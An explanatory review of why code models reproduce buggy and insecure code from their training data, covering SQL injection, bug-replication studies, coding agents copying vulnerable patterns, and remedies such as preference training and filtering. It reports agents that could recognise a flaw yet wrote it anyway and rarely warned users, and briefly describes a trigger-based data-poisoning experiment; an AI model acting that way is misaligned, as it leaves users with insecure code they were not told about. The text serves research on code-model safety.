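# Code models trained on low-quality code: preference training and data filtering as remedies

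## What does a model learn from code of mixed quality?

A code model is a language model that writes computer programs, usually from a description in English or from the first lines of a file. Developers train it on source code that programmers have published, much of it on hosting sites such as GitHub. This code includes carefully reviewed libraries, student exercises and abandoned experiments, and some of it contains bugs and security holes. A typical example is Codex, the OpenAI model behind the early versions of GitHub Copilot. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) describes how OpenAI collected 179 GB of Python files from 54 million public repositories and filtered them down to 159 GB. The filters removed files that looked machine-generated, had very long lines or contained few letters or digits. They did not check whether a program worked or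 was safe to run.

A small job that a great many programs contain will serve as the example throughout: finding a user by name in a database. The program sends the database a query in SQL, the standard query language, and the name comes from whoever is using the program. One way to write this joins the name into the text of the query:

```python
def find_user(cur, name):
    cur.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'")
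    return cur.fetchall()
```

The other way puts a placeholder in the query and hands over the name separately, as a bound parameter:

```python
def find_user(cur, name):
    cur.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?", (name,))
    return cur.fetchall()
```

Both versions find Alice. Only the second is safe against a hostile user, and public code contains plenty of each.

### Next-token prediction

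Pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, repeats one exercise over a very large body of text and code. The model receives the beginning of a document and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word, a piece of a word or a symbol). The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that came next. The penalty at each step, called the cross-entropy loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, and it has no term for the quality of the document.

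Suppose, purely for illustration, that 80% of the lookups in the training data join strings and 20% bind parameters, and that nothing earlier in the file gives away which is coming. If the model puts probability q on the joined version, its average loss is

−(0.8 × ln q + 0.2 × ln(1 − q))

The derivative is zero at q = 0.8, where the loss reaches its minimum of 0.50 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). A model that wrote the safe version 99% of the time would have a loss of 3.69 nats, and one that joined strings 99% of the time would have a loss of 0.93. Training would push either model back toward q = 0.8, so it teaches the model to join strings most of the time but also to keep writing the safe version some of the time.

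*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) gives the general result that the expected loss equals a constant plus the KL divergence between the data distribution and the model's. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero only when the two are identical. The expected loss is therefore lowest when the model reproduces the frequencies of both good and bad code in its data.

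No real model matches the distribution of its training data exactly. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this would take a prohibitive amount of data, but they give a reason to expect rough agreement. If the outputs that a model rates as likely appeared more or less often in the data than its probabilities imply, rescaling those probabilities would lower the loss, and training tends to make such easy improvements. They also prove that a model whose probabilities fit the data well will produce some errors even when every training document is correct, for instance because some facts follow no learnable pattern. Not every bug can therefore be blamed on the data, though errors in the documents cause additional ones.

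### From base model to assistant

A base model has been pre-trained but not trained further. It continues documents. Given the first line of `find_user`, it completes the code in a way that is typical of files that begin with that line.

Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller or more specialised set of examples, usually with the same loss, so the model shifts toward the frequencies of the new set. Codex is a fine-tuned GPT model, but the argument about frequencies still applies to it because nobody had selected its GitHub files for correctness or security. Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned a second model, Codex-S, on standalone functions with correct implementations, and the share of test problems solved at the first attempt rose from 28.8% to 37.7%.

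In preference training, a person or a program picks the better of two outputs for the same request, and training makes similar outputs more likely. In the older form, a separate reward model is first trained to predict these judgments, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce outputs with high predicted reward. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. Both methods penalise the language model for moving far from the reference model, which is the model as it was before preference training. In a closely related method, training on verifiable rewards, a program such as a test suite scores each output.

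### Four meanings of good code

All of this assumes that someone can tell better output from worse, which for code depends on what "better" means. *Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 114 papers and sorted the defects of generated code into eight dimensions, including correctness, security and maintainability. "Quality" is also often used in a narrower sense, to mean conformity to a style guide.

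Code is correct if it does what the task requires, which is usually measured with a set of tests. HumanEval, the benchmark that Chen and colleagues built for Codex, has 164 hand-written problems with an average of 7.7 tests each, and a solution counts as correct only if it passes all of them. Tests cover only the inputs that their author thought of.

Security concerns how a program behaves when someone gives it malicious input. The most direct way to measure it is to attack the program. BaxBench, a benchmark in which models write whole web applications, runs functional tests and then real exploits on each application. An application counts as correct and secure only if it passes the tests and no exploit succeeds (*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, 2026). Using a static analyser, a program that looks for defects in code without running it, takes less work. In *SoK*, a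 survey of secure code generation, Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026) prefer exploits because static analysis both raises false alarms and misses real vulnerabilities. However, a failed exploit shows only that the program withstood that particular attack.

Maintainability is how easily somebody can change the code later without breaking it. He et al. list oversized functions, deep nesting and excessive coupling between parts among the common faults. Static analysers can count some of these and a human reviewer can judge the rest, but the difficulty they cause appears only when someone edits the program. Style is much easier to check. *PEP 8*, the standard style guide for Python (van Rossum, Warsaw and Coghlan, 2001), prescribes four-space indentation, lines of at most 79 characters and conventions for naming and spacing, and a style checker can test most of these rules.

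The database lookup shows how much these measures can differ. A joined query behaves correctly only while the name contains no single quote mark. If a user types `x' OR 'a'='a`, the quote mark after the x ends the name early and the rest becomes part of the command. The database then returns the whole table, because 'a' equals 'a' for every row. With a bound parameter, the database treats the whole string as a name and finds no match. The flaw in the first version is called SQL injection, and it is entry *CWE-89* in the public list of software weaknesses kept by MITRE, an American non-profit. It ranks second in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), up from third the year before.

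The same flaw also causes an ordinary bug for a user called O'Reilly, because the quote mark in the name breaks the query. A programmer might patch this by deleting quote marks from names before adding them to the query. This stops the attack, but the search still fails because the program now looks for OReilly.

| Version of `find_user` | Test: Alice | Test: O'Reilly | Injection attack | Static analyser | PEP 8 |
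|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joined strings | passes | fails | succeeds | warning | conforms |
| Joined strings, quote marks deleted | passes | fails | fails | warning | conforms |
| Bound parameter, careless spacing | passes | passes | fails | no warning | violates |

The static analyser in the table is Bandit, a tool for Python. Its rule against such queries, *B608*, flags SQL-like text used in string building. It reports low confidence, or medium if the code passes the string directly to a database call. Since Bandit never runs the program, it also warns about the second row, where this particular attack fails. No column measures maintainability. If a project repeated the safe version, neatly formatted, in forty files, it would pass every check, but renaming one database column would take forty edits.

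Current models still write code that works but is insecure. Patir and colleagues tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini on CWEval, a set of 119 short programming tasks with functional and security tests. It passed the functional tests on 84.9% of tasks and both kinds on 60.5%, so nearly three in ten of its working answers failed the security tests. Making code more secure can also break it. When the researchers had the smaller model Qwen2.5-14B criticise and revise its own code for security, it removed a dangerous system command from one program, which also removed the output the task required.

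### Knowing a mistake and making it

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced DPO, distinguishes between understanding bad code and writing it. It argues that a coding assistant should understand common programming mistakes so that it can correct them, but that training should bias the code it writes toward the "(potentially rare) high-quality coding ability present in its training data". The paper compares this to a misconception that 50% of people believe, which a model should be aware of but certainly should not assert in 50% of its answers.

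The parallel is consistent with next-token prediction if a misconception held by half of all people also appears as fact in half of the text about it. That may not be so, because people often write about a misconception in order to correct it. The misconception is also an easier case than code, because at 50% the right answer is already as common as the wrong one, whereas good code may be scarce. The paper uses the passage as motivation and does not test it. Its experiments covered the sentiment of generated text, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, and none of them involved code.

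Patir and colleagues come closer to measuring the distinction. They used one language model to turn published secure-programming rules into questions with fixed answers and another to check the results, which left 6,382 questions. The four systems they tested, including GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, averaged between 86% and 97% correct, depending on the system and the rulebook. So the knowledge is largely there, but the code is often insecure anyway. It is less clear whether the problem is selection or skill, since answering a question about a rule is easier than applying it in a working program.

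Chen and colleagues had already distinguished misalignment from incompetence in the Codex paper. Informally, they call a system misaligned if it is "capable" of a task that its users want done but "chooses" not to do it (the scare quotes are theirs), and incompetent if it lacks the ability. An appendix replaces both quoted words with conditions that an experimenter can check. A model is capable of a task if it can be made to perform it through prompting, fine-tuning on far less data than pre-training used, or some other method that draws out latent ability. It is misaligned if it gives one output where the user would prefer another, is capable of the preferred one, and is capable of telling apart the situations in which users want each. This definition doesn't require a motive, so a model that can write both versions of `find_user`, and can tell that the user wants the safe one, is misaligned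 if it joins strings because most of its training files did. On these grounds, they predicted that Codex would continue buggy code with more bugs, and it did so in their experiment.

By this standard, part of the insecurity that Patir and colleagues found is misalignment. Adding a security reminder to the prompt raised GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini's score on the combined measure from 60.5% to 72.3%, and giving it a file system and a shell raised it to 91.6%. The reminder raised Qwen2.5-14B's score only from 41.2% to 42.9%, as expected if more of the weaker model's failures came from incompetence. The original Codex also had failures of incompetence, since each further step in a chain of simple instructions cut its success rate by a factor of two or three.

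Whether a model is capable of a task is less clear when it succeeds only rarely. Codex solved 28.8% of the HumanEval problems with one attempt each, but for 70.2% of the problems, at least one of a hundred attempts passed the tests. Chen and colleagues show one problem on which a single attempt succeeds with probability 0.005. It is hard to call a model capable of something it manages once in two hundred attempts, unless a little further training can make it succeed routinely.

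### Three places to intervene

The same appendix lists three remedies that researchers have since pursued. The first is to select good behaviour after pre-training, either by preference training or by fine-tuning on good code. The second is data filtering, which removes buggy or insecure code before training. The third, conditional training, keeps all the data but labels each piece by quality, then prompts the model for "high quality" when it is in use.

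Filtering removes examples of the errors that Rafailov and colleagues want an assistant to understand, while labelling keeps them and marks them as bad. Preference training starts from a model trained on all the code, and it depends on that model producing good code often enough for it to be rewarded. All three methods need a judge of quality, whether that is a test suite, a static analyser, a learned classifier or a person. A judge that ran only the Alice test would accept all three rows of the table. Chen and colleagues doubted that people could judge code unaided, because most find it hard to write code without bugs, and suggested giving human raters automated tests and formal verification tools.

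## How much of the bad code in its training data does a model reproduce?

If training makes a model match the frequencies in its data, bad code should be about as common in its output as in the data. Outsiders cannot check this for most models because few developers publish their training data. In *Model See, Model Do?*, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) found open training data for only two of the fifty top-scoring models on EvalPlus, a coding benchmark. Both were versions of StarCoder2. BigCode, an open research collaboration, trained StarCoder2 on The Stack v2, a public collection of source code in more than 600 languages.

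### Known bugs in The Stack v2

In *Cracks in The Stack*, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025) estimated how many files in the collection have since been corrected. They matched its 583 million distinct files against World of Code, a database of the version histories of nearly all public open-source projects. For each file, they looked for a commit (a recorded change to a project) that replaced it with a newer version. If the commit's message contained a word such as "fix", "bug" or "problem", they counted the old version as buggy.

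In random samples, 17.30% of the files had a newer version, and bug-fix commits had updated 17.31% of those. This suggests that about 3% of the collection is code with a known and corrected bug. In BigCode's smaller edition, which leaves out near-duplicates, the figures are 10.18% and 14.36%, or about 1.5% of the files. That edition still contains 19,944 files whose newer versions fix a flaw listed in CVE, the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities. Most of the newer versions already existed when BigCode built the collection in 2024, since the median update dates from June 2020.

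The true share of buggy files could be lower or higher than 3%. It could be lower because the average fix commit changed about six of the sampled collection's files, and probably not all six contained the bug. Identifying fixes by keyword is also unreliable, since three of the 20 commits that the researchers checked by hand were not clearly fixes. The share could be higher because 58% of the files never changed after their creation, and the history does not show bugs that nobody fixed. Jahanshahi and Mockus suspect that these unchanged files saw little use, but they did not test this. They also did not train a model, so their audit does not show how much of the buggy code a model would reproduce.

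### Testing models with bugs and their fixes

Researchers measure reproduction by comparing two versions of the same line of code, one with a programmer's original bug and one with the bug fixed. They give a model the code above the line and see which version it writes. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a Java line that should have called `p2.getPathIterator(null)`, where both the programmer and GPT-3.5 wrote `p1` instead of `p2`.

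*Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs* (Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) tested Codex on 16,899 pairs of buggy and fixed code from ManySStuBs4J, a dataset of Java bugs that programmers fixed by changing a single statement. The larger of two Codex models wrote the known bug almost twice as often as the known fix (4,452 times versus 2,267). Its other 10,180 completions matched neither version. The researchers read a sample of 401 of these and judged about 90% incorrect, which suggests that Codex got the line right in about one case in five.

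Codex may not have learned these particular bugs from its training data. Developers had fixed all of them by February 2019, before OpenAI collected the data, so it was more likely to contain the fixed files, unless old copies survived in other projects. Jesse and colleagues could not check because OpenAI had not published the data.

Al-Kaswan and colleagues used the same 16,899 pairs but chose models whose training data included The Stack v2, which let them search that collection for both versions of every line. The models were three sizes of StarCoder2, Mellum from JetBrains and SmolLM3 from Hugging Face. The search tool, Data Portraits, cuts each file into consecutive blocks of 50 characters, not counting spaces, and stores a fingerprint of every block. Any passage of at least 99 characters must contain a complete block, so the researchers extended shorter lines to 99 characters with the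 surrounding code.

For 11,286 pairs (67%), neither the bug nor the fix was in The Stack v2. Both were there for 2,169 pairs (13%), only the bug for 1,109 (7%) and only the fix for 2,335 (14%). So when the collection contained just one version, it was usually the fix. The count for "both" may be too high, because a match shows only that a block of 50 characters appears in the collection, and a bug often differs from its fix by a single word. If the matching block falls in code that the two versions share, both count as present even when only one is.

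Each model then wrote five completions for every pair, and the researchers counted how many exactly matched the bug or the fix. In all four groups, the models wrote the bug far more often than the fix. They reproduced the bug most often when only the bug was in the data. When only the fix was there, StarCoder2 wrote the fix slightly more often than in the other groups, and SmolLM3 hardly more often. Even when neither version was in The Stack v2, the models wrote the bug more often than the fix, although most completions matched neither, so copying the exact line cannot fully explain the result. Al-Kaswan and colleagues suggest that these bugs are "natural", meaning that programmers slip into familiar patterns and a model that has learned those patterns makes the same mistakes.

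Differences in how long the bugs lasted also make it harder to say how much seeing a bug in training affects whether a model reproduces it. The bugs that appeared in the data without their fixes had lasted for 14,152 commits on average, against 6,373 where only the fix appeared. A bug that lasts that long may look like ordinary code, and a model might write it for the same reason, whether or not it had seen that line. Jesse and colleagues found a similar pattern for Codex. Developers had taken a median of 265 commits to fix the bugs it reproduced, compared with 106 for the bugs where it wrote the fix.

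### Preferring the fix but writing the bug

A model can also be tested without having it write anything. Al-Kaswan and colleagues scored the buggy line and the fixed line by combining the probabilities that each model assigned to their tokens. They tried several scores, which gave conflicting results. The table gives the share of pairs of lines in which the fix scored better, as a range over StarCoder2-7B, Mellum and SmolLM3.

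| Score | Only the fix in the data | Only the bug in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability | 68–72% | 77–79% |
| Highest token probability | 54–58% | 60–70% |
| Geometric mean | 54–64% | 44–47% |
| Arithmetic mean | 50–62% | 38–40% |

The researchers conclude from the first row that the model "knows" that the fix should be more probable, but that sampling can still produce the bug. If they are right, preference training would only have to bring out a preference the model already has.

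However, the lowest token probability is a poor guide to which version a model assigns the higher probability. Suppose the two versions differ in two tokens, and the model gives the bug's tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 and the fix's tokens 0.3 and 0.3. The fix has the higher lowest probability, 0.3 against 0.2. But the probability of writing a whole version is the product of its token probabilities, which is 0.12 for the bug and 0.09 for the fix. The model would therefore write the bug more often, which is consistent with the probabilities it assigns to the two versions.

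The first row is also odd if the score measures something learned from the data. Seeing the fix in training should strengthen a model's preference for it, but the preference is weaker when the data contained only the fix than when it contained only the bug. Length may be part of the reason, since a longer line has more tokens and so more chances of containing an improbable one. For StarCoder2-7B, the fix was the longer version in 59% of the pairs where the data contained only the fix, compared with 48% where it contained only the bug.

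The two means use every token, and they mostly favour whichever version was in the data. So does perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts a text. For *n* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, it is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

where lower is better. Where only the bug was in the data, StarCoder2-7B and SmolLM3 preferred the bug by this measure in 56% of pairs, while Mellum preferred the fix in 58%. The figure for Mellum is probably an error. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean, so the two must always pick the same version, yet Mellum's geometric mean favours the fix in only 47% of these pairs. Its perplexity figures are also identical to those that the paper reports for a different set of pairs, which suggests a copying mistake. On the geometric mean, all three models lean toward the bug.

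The influence of the training data is clearest when the bug is a wrong numerical constant. For these bugs, Mellum's geometric mean favoured the fix in 87 pairs and the bug in 31 when only the fix was in the data. When only the bug was in the data, it favoured the bug in 102 pairs and the fix in 56. The surrounding code often gives little reason to expect one number over another, so the number in the training data has more influence. When the bug was a wrong operator, all the models favoured the fix regardless of which version was in the data.

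There is some evidence of a real preference for correct code. In pairs where neither version was in The Stack v2, the geometric mean favoured the fix in 56% to 57% of cases, a much weaker preference than the first row of the table suggests. The models still wrote more bugs than fixes in this group. Both results can hold because the score counts every pair equally, while an exact match is likely only where the model gives one version a high probability, and those may be the pairs in which the bug is the familiar pattern.

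Chen and colleagues' test of capability, whether a model can be made to do the right thing, is more direct than any of these scores. Jesse and colleagues in effect ran a version of it by having a second model describe the missing line in a comment, which they added to the prompt. The number of times Codex wrote the fix rose from 2,267 to 5,149, and the number of times it wrote the bug rose from 4,452 to 5,329. The second model had seen the corrected line, so its comments could have revealed part of the answer. But comments based on the buggy line also raised the number of fixes, to 3,880, although the number of bugs rose to 6,072. Codex could evidently write many of the fixes it had not written at first.

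### Prompts that end where somebody made a mistake

The pairs come from project histories, so every prompt in these tests stops just before a line that a programmer got wrong. A model that imitated those programmers perfectly would write the bug every time, even though Jesse and colleagues cite an estimate of only one such bug per 1,600 lines of code. The ratio of two bugs to one fix therefore applies to places where programmers made mistakes and does not measure how much of a model's code is buggy overall. Al-Kaswan and colleagues add that the code above a line may allow several valid completions. The model is not given the rest of the project or the failure that later led somebody to correct the line.

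Guo and colleagues matched 546 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs, with 546 ordinary lines of similar structure, taken from the same files where possible. All seven models they tested reproduced the ordinary lines more often than they wrote the fixes, so the places where programmers make mistakes are evidently harder for models too. GPT-4, for example, exactly matched 29.85% of the ordinary lines and 12.27% of the fixes.

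The ratio of bugs to fixes was much lower than the two to one that Jesse and colleagues had found for Codex. GPT-4o wrote the exact bug 152 times and the exact fix 151 times, and the seven models together produced 415 exact bugs and 495 exact fixes. The ratio had also varied among the models Jesse and colleagues tested, from about 1.9 for the smallest version of a model called CodeGen to 1.3 for the largest.

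GPT-4o may also have memorised the test. It reproduced one of the two historical versions word for word for 55.5% of the buggy lines, but only 33.5% of the ordinary lines word for word. Researchers have used Defects4J widely since 2014, so both the bugs and the fixes could easily be in GPT-4o's training data. If they are, the even split is weak evidence of how the model writes new code.

The results for security are similar. *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?* (Asare, Nagappan and Asokan, 2022) prompted Copilot with the code that preceded real vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs. Copilot reproduced the vulnerable code about 33% of the time and the fixed code about 25% of the time. It was more likely to write vulnerable code when the vulnerability was older.

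An earlier paper, *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021), reported a higher figure, finding that about 40% of 1,689 programs completed by Copilot were vulnerable. Pearce and colleagues wrote their 89 scenarios so that a naive working answer could be insecure, and they did not check whether the programs worked. The figure is useful as history, but it describes Copilot's technical preview on tasks that invited mistakes, so it does not estimate the rate in everyday programming or for current models.

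### Evidence that the data is the cause

None of these studies changed the training data, so they can't show that bad code in the data causes bad code in the output. Showing that requires comparing models that differ only in their training data. A review by He and colleagues describes 12 links between problems in training data and problems in generated code. The evidence is stronger for some links than for others, even among the main ones that concern code quality.

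| Training data | Generated code | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Code that does not compile | Incorrect programs | Controlled pre-training experiment |
| Malicious code planted on purpose | The same malicious code | Controlled experiment |
| Ordinary vulnerabilities | Vulnerable programs | Correlation |
| Calls to outdated functions | Calls to outdated functions | Correlation |
| Poorly structured code | Code that is hard to maintain | One paper's interpretation |

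The link is best supported for correctness. Fujii and colleagues kept the model's architecture, the amount of training and the rest of the data the same, and found that removing code that failed to compile made the generated programs correct more often. The effect can be small, though. When Improta and colleagues compared models trained on data from before and after a clean-up, the share of invalid output fell only from 7.13% to 6.68%. Both experiments concern defects that software can detect without running the program. A file with the `p1` mistake compiles, so these results do not show what removing such files would do.

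In the controlled experiment on security, researchers added malicious hardware designs to the training data, each with a trigger, and the trained model produced the malicious code when a prompt contained the trigger. This shows that a model can learn a vulnerability from its data. The experiment did not measure how much insecurity comes from ordinary flawed code, such as database queries built by joining strings, which has no special trigger and appears alongside safe versions. For these vulnerabilities, He and colleagues rely on work such as Jahanshahi and Mockus's audit of training data, which tested no model, and Asare and colleagues' tests of Copilot, whose training data they did not examine. The two sets of findings are consistent, but neither study measured the effect of removing the vulnerable files.

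There is even less evidence on maintainability. He et al. found only one paper on the link between training data and maintainability, which measured structural faults in generated code and suggested that they came from training on uncurated public code. The same faults may come from other problems with the data, from the prompt, or from the way the model chooses its output.

Models can also learn good practices from public code. One paper in the review compared how generated and human-written programs handle invalid input, and the generated code did at least as well in 94.2% of the cases examined. The paper suggests that the models learned to check inputs from their training data. This is also an interpretation, with no more experimental support than the explanation for poor structure.

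## Why does the same model write secure code in one file and insecure code in another?

Earlier code in a file usually indicates whether the next lookup will bind parameters or join strings, because programmers tend to stick with the method they have already used. A model that predicts tokens well has to learn this pattern, so how often it writes insecure code depends on the code already in its context. The `find_user` example left this out by assuming that 80% of lookups join strings and that nothing earlier in the file indicates which method comes next.

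### A mixture of authors

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that a model trained on documents by many people has to work out what sort of author probably wrote the beginning of a document in order to continue it well. If authors fall into types, the probability of the next token is

P(next token | context) = Σₐ P(*a* | context) × P(next token | *a*, context)

where *a* runs over the types. The predictions for each type count in proportion to the probability that such an author wrote the context.

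Suppose that 10% of the authors in the training data are careful. They make a database function insecure 5% of the time, and everyone else does so 50% of the time. If the file already contains one insecure function, the probability that its author is careful falls from 10% to 1.1%:

(0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.011

If the neighbouring function is secure, the same calculation with 0.95 in place of 0.05 raises the probability to 17%.

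The effect on the next function is smaller. It has a 49.5% chance of being insecure after the insecure neighbour and 42% after the secure one, because the author probably isn't careful in either case. After five secure functions, the chance that the author is careful is 73%, and the chance that the next function is insecure drops to 17%. A single neighbour can have a large effect only if authors are more consistent than this. If every programmer always wrote queries the same way, one function would be enough to predict the next.

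This account describes the model's behaviour, and the network might produce the same behaviour by copying nearby patterns without representing authors at all. Andreas did find something like a representation of the author inside a very small network. He generated 10,000 short articles for an imaginary encyclopaedia with three types of author. One type believed one set of statements, another believed a different set, and the third believed everything in both. He trained the network on the articles without labelling their authors. A simple classifier could then identify the author's type from the network's internal state partway through a new article, with 98% accuracy. When he set the network's initial state to the average for one type, 89% of what it generated matched that type's beliefs. Andreas adds that real language models do not infer authors so cleanly, or they would contradict themselves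 less often within a document. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) proposes a similar hypothesis about facts, in which a model infers from the context whether a truthful or an untruthful kind of writer produced it and continues as that kind of writer would.

### Bugs and insecure functions in the prompt

The first evidence for code came from Codex. Chen and colleagues took 30 HumanEval problems and wrote a solution with a subtle bug for each. One of these functions should list the planets between two others. The buggy version works for Jupiter and Neptune but returns nothing for Earth and Mercury, because it assumes the first planet is closer to the Sun. The researchers then gave Codex 158 problems alone, after three examples with correct solutions, or after three examples with buggy solutions. The examples never included the problem Codex had to solve.

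Codex solved fewer problems when the examples in its prompt were buggy than when they were correct, and the gap was wider for larger models. The paper gives the pass rates only in graphs. Adding the instruction "write correct code even if the previous code contains bugs" helped only a little. Codex also did worse with no examples than with correct ones.

If larger models are better at detecting subtle bugs, the mixture model would explain why the gap grows with model size. Chen and colleagues considered another explanation, that buggy examples worsen the model's output simply because they are so unusual. They thought this unlikely to matter much, because GitHub contains a lot of poor code and they had chosen common bugs, such as off-by-one errors.

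In a related experiment from *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023), Dinh, Zhao and colleagues put the bug in the unfinished function itself. When they changed an operator in the code that the model had to continue, CodeGen-2B-Mono's pass rate fell by more than half. This is weaker evidence that models imitate careless authors, because the task was also harder when the model had to notice the wrong operator and work around it.

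In an early test for SQL injection, Pearce and colleagues asked Copilot to complete a function that removes an email address from a database, then made one change at a time to the rest of the file.

| Change to the file | Vulnerable completions |
|---|---|
| None | 6 of 25 |
| Secure database function added | 0 of 18 |
| Vulnerable database function added | 17 of 18 |
| Author given as Andrey Petrov, who wrote a popular Python library | 4 of 25 |
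| Author given as Hammond Pearce | 11 of 24 |
| Words misspelled | 13 of 23 |
| Comment reworded, same meaning | 10 of 25 |
| "In a secure manner" added to the comment | 10 of 25 |

The neighbouring function almost completely determined the outcome, as we would expect if programmers rarely mix the two kinds of query in one file. With about 25 completions for each version of a single task, only the two neighbouring functions had clear effects. A harmless rewording of the comment moved the count from 6 to 10, as did an explicit request for security. The names and misspellings also look like clues about the author, and Pearce and colleagues had hoped that Petrov's name would lead the model to write better code, but their effects were not clearly larger than that of the rewording.

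### Insecure code in whole repositories

Programmers now often hand tasks to coding agents, which are language models with tools for searching a project, editing its files and running programs. An agent chooses which existing code to read. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents pick up flaws from the code they read. It gave agents identical tasks and changed only the security of nearby code.

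In the first of two experiments, agents wrote the server-side code, or backend, for 24 web applications in each of four programming frameworks, making 96 backends. The project folder was either empty or contained up to five finished applications that the new one didn't need. These neighbours worked correctly, and the researchers had made them either secure or vulnerable to kinds of attack that could also affect the new application. A backend counted as a success if it passed all functional tests and withstood all the exploits. The table shows how the neighbours changed the success rate, in percentage points, compared with an empty folder. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the averages in the paper.

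| Agent | Insecure neighbours | Secure neighbours | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | −4.5 | +1.4 | 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.1 | about +2.8 | about 4.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about −3.5 | +9.0 | 12.5 |
| Average | −3.4 | +4.4 | 7.8 |

The second experiment used real C and C++ projects. For each of 20 tasks, the researchers removed code where there had once been a memory-safety bug, which lets a program read or write outside the memory it should use. They described what the missing code should do without mentioning the danger. Each task had two versions, one in which similar code elsewhere in the project contained the necessary check and one in which it did not. An agent's code counted as secure if the project compiled and did not crash on an input known to trigger the original bug.

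The difference was much larger here, with the share of secure code averaging 35.4 percentage points lower across five agents (GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra) when the similar code was insecure. The gaps ranged from 25 to 49 points, and GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest, falling from 91% to 42%. One task, from the smart-card software OpenSC, involved adding an identifier to the end of a file path. GPT-5.6 Sol read a neighbouring file with similar logic and copied its check that the path would fit in memory, but left the check out when the researchers had removed it from that file.

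Sun and colleagues suggest that the effect is larger in the C and C++ projects because the agents had to read the surrounding code to do the task, while they could ignore the neighbouring backends. The two figures also come from different comparisons. The backend figure of 3.4 points is the harm done by insecure neighbours compared with no neighbours. The C and C++ projects had no neutral version, so the 35.4 points compare insecure code with secure code and combine the harm from bad examples with the help from good ones. The same comparison for the backends gives 7.8 points.

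Prompts changed the size of the effect. When agents were told to follow the existing structure and style, they gained more from secure neighbouring code and lost more from insecure code. For GLM 5.3, the loss in the backend tasks doubled to 9 points. In C and C++, the same instruction widened the gap for every agent, up to 55 points for GPT-5.6 Sol. A warning not to bring in bugs from existing code narrowed the gap in C and C++ for every agent. In the backend tasks, the warning removed the loss for Claude Opus 5 and reduced it for GLM 5.3, but made no difference for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reduced the benefit of secure neighbouring code compared with the instruction to follow the existing style. The agents seem to have relied less on existing code, whether or not it was secure.

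A general reminder to follow security best practices made code more secure in both versions of the C and C++ tasks. With this reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol always wrote secure code when the similar code was secure, but only 68% of the time when the similar code was insecure.

Sun and colleagues then asked three of the agents about the vulnerable C and C++ code they had just written. The researchers asked whether the code contained any bugs in one copy of the conversation, and why the agent had written it this way in another.

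When asked to review, GPT-6 Astra found the bug 75.8% of the time, GLM 5.3 69.7% and Claude Opus 5.5 64.2%, an average of 69.9%. When asked to explain, the three agents said in 76.5% of cases that they had followed similar vulnerable code elsewhere in the project, and this rate differed little between agents.

A review counted only if it identified the specific bug. In most cases, then, the agent could recognise the flaw but had written it anyway, which fits Chen and colleagues' definition of misalignment better than incompetence. Without being asked, Claude Opus 5.5 warned the user about the bug at the end of 11.8% of its vulnerable runs and Claude Opus 5 did so in 5.9%, while the other three agents never did.

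The explanations deserve less weight than the reviews, because an agent looking back at its own code may give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with how it wrote the code. The main evidence for imitation is the comparison between secure and insecure projects, in which nothing else changed.

The experiment doesn't show that working in an insecure project usually makes a 35.4-point difference. The 20 pairs come from five projects, and 16 of them come from three (FFmpeg, Ghostscript and OpenSC). Each agent attempted each version five times, but repeating one task reveals little about performance on others. The researchers also chose places where similar code existed elsewhere in the project and made that code secure or insecure by hand, whereas a real project may contain examples of both. The C and C++ tasks had no functional tests, so code that compiled and survived one known attack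 counted as a success even if it did its job badly.

### Careless authors or copied patterns?

Nearby insecure code seems to make a model repeat the same kind of flaw, rather than expect a careless author in general. Sun and colleagues tested this with backends whose vulnerabilities could not occur in the new application. If the model expected a careless author, these backends should still have made its code worse, but their effects were small and inconsistent, even when the prompt told agents to follow the existing style. When the researchers made the neighbouring backends vulnerable to just one kind of attack, the new code mostly became more vulnerable to that kind alone. Fine-tuning on insecure code, by contrast, can lead to misbehaviour far outside programming.

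The mixture model can explain this if its types of programmer are narrow, such as programmers who check file paths but store passwords carelessly. But then it predicts much the same behavior as a simpler explanation, that the code model repeats whatever relevant pattern it has just seen.

Secure code nearby may also help because the model can copy its security checks. In *A.S.E 2.0*, Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026) built 145 tasks from real vulnerabilities in 51 projects and varied which parts of each project a model could see. In one task, GPT-5.4 had to write code that reads the dimensions of a GIF image. With four different selections of code from the project, its program worked but always crashed on an image of zero width. A fifth selection included the reader for another image format, which rejects such images, and GPT-5.4 copied the check every time.

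Even a model that imitates a careful author can't guess some safeguards, because they depend on rules in files it hasn't seen. In one task from the medical-records system OpenEMR, users needed a particular permission to amend a patient's record, and that rule appeared only in a different file. Models failed all 18 attempts when they saw only the file they were editing, but succeeded in 12 of 18 when they also saw the relevant safeguards and the code that led to them.

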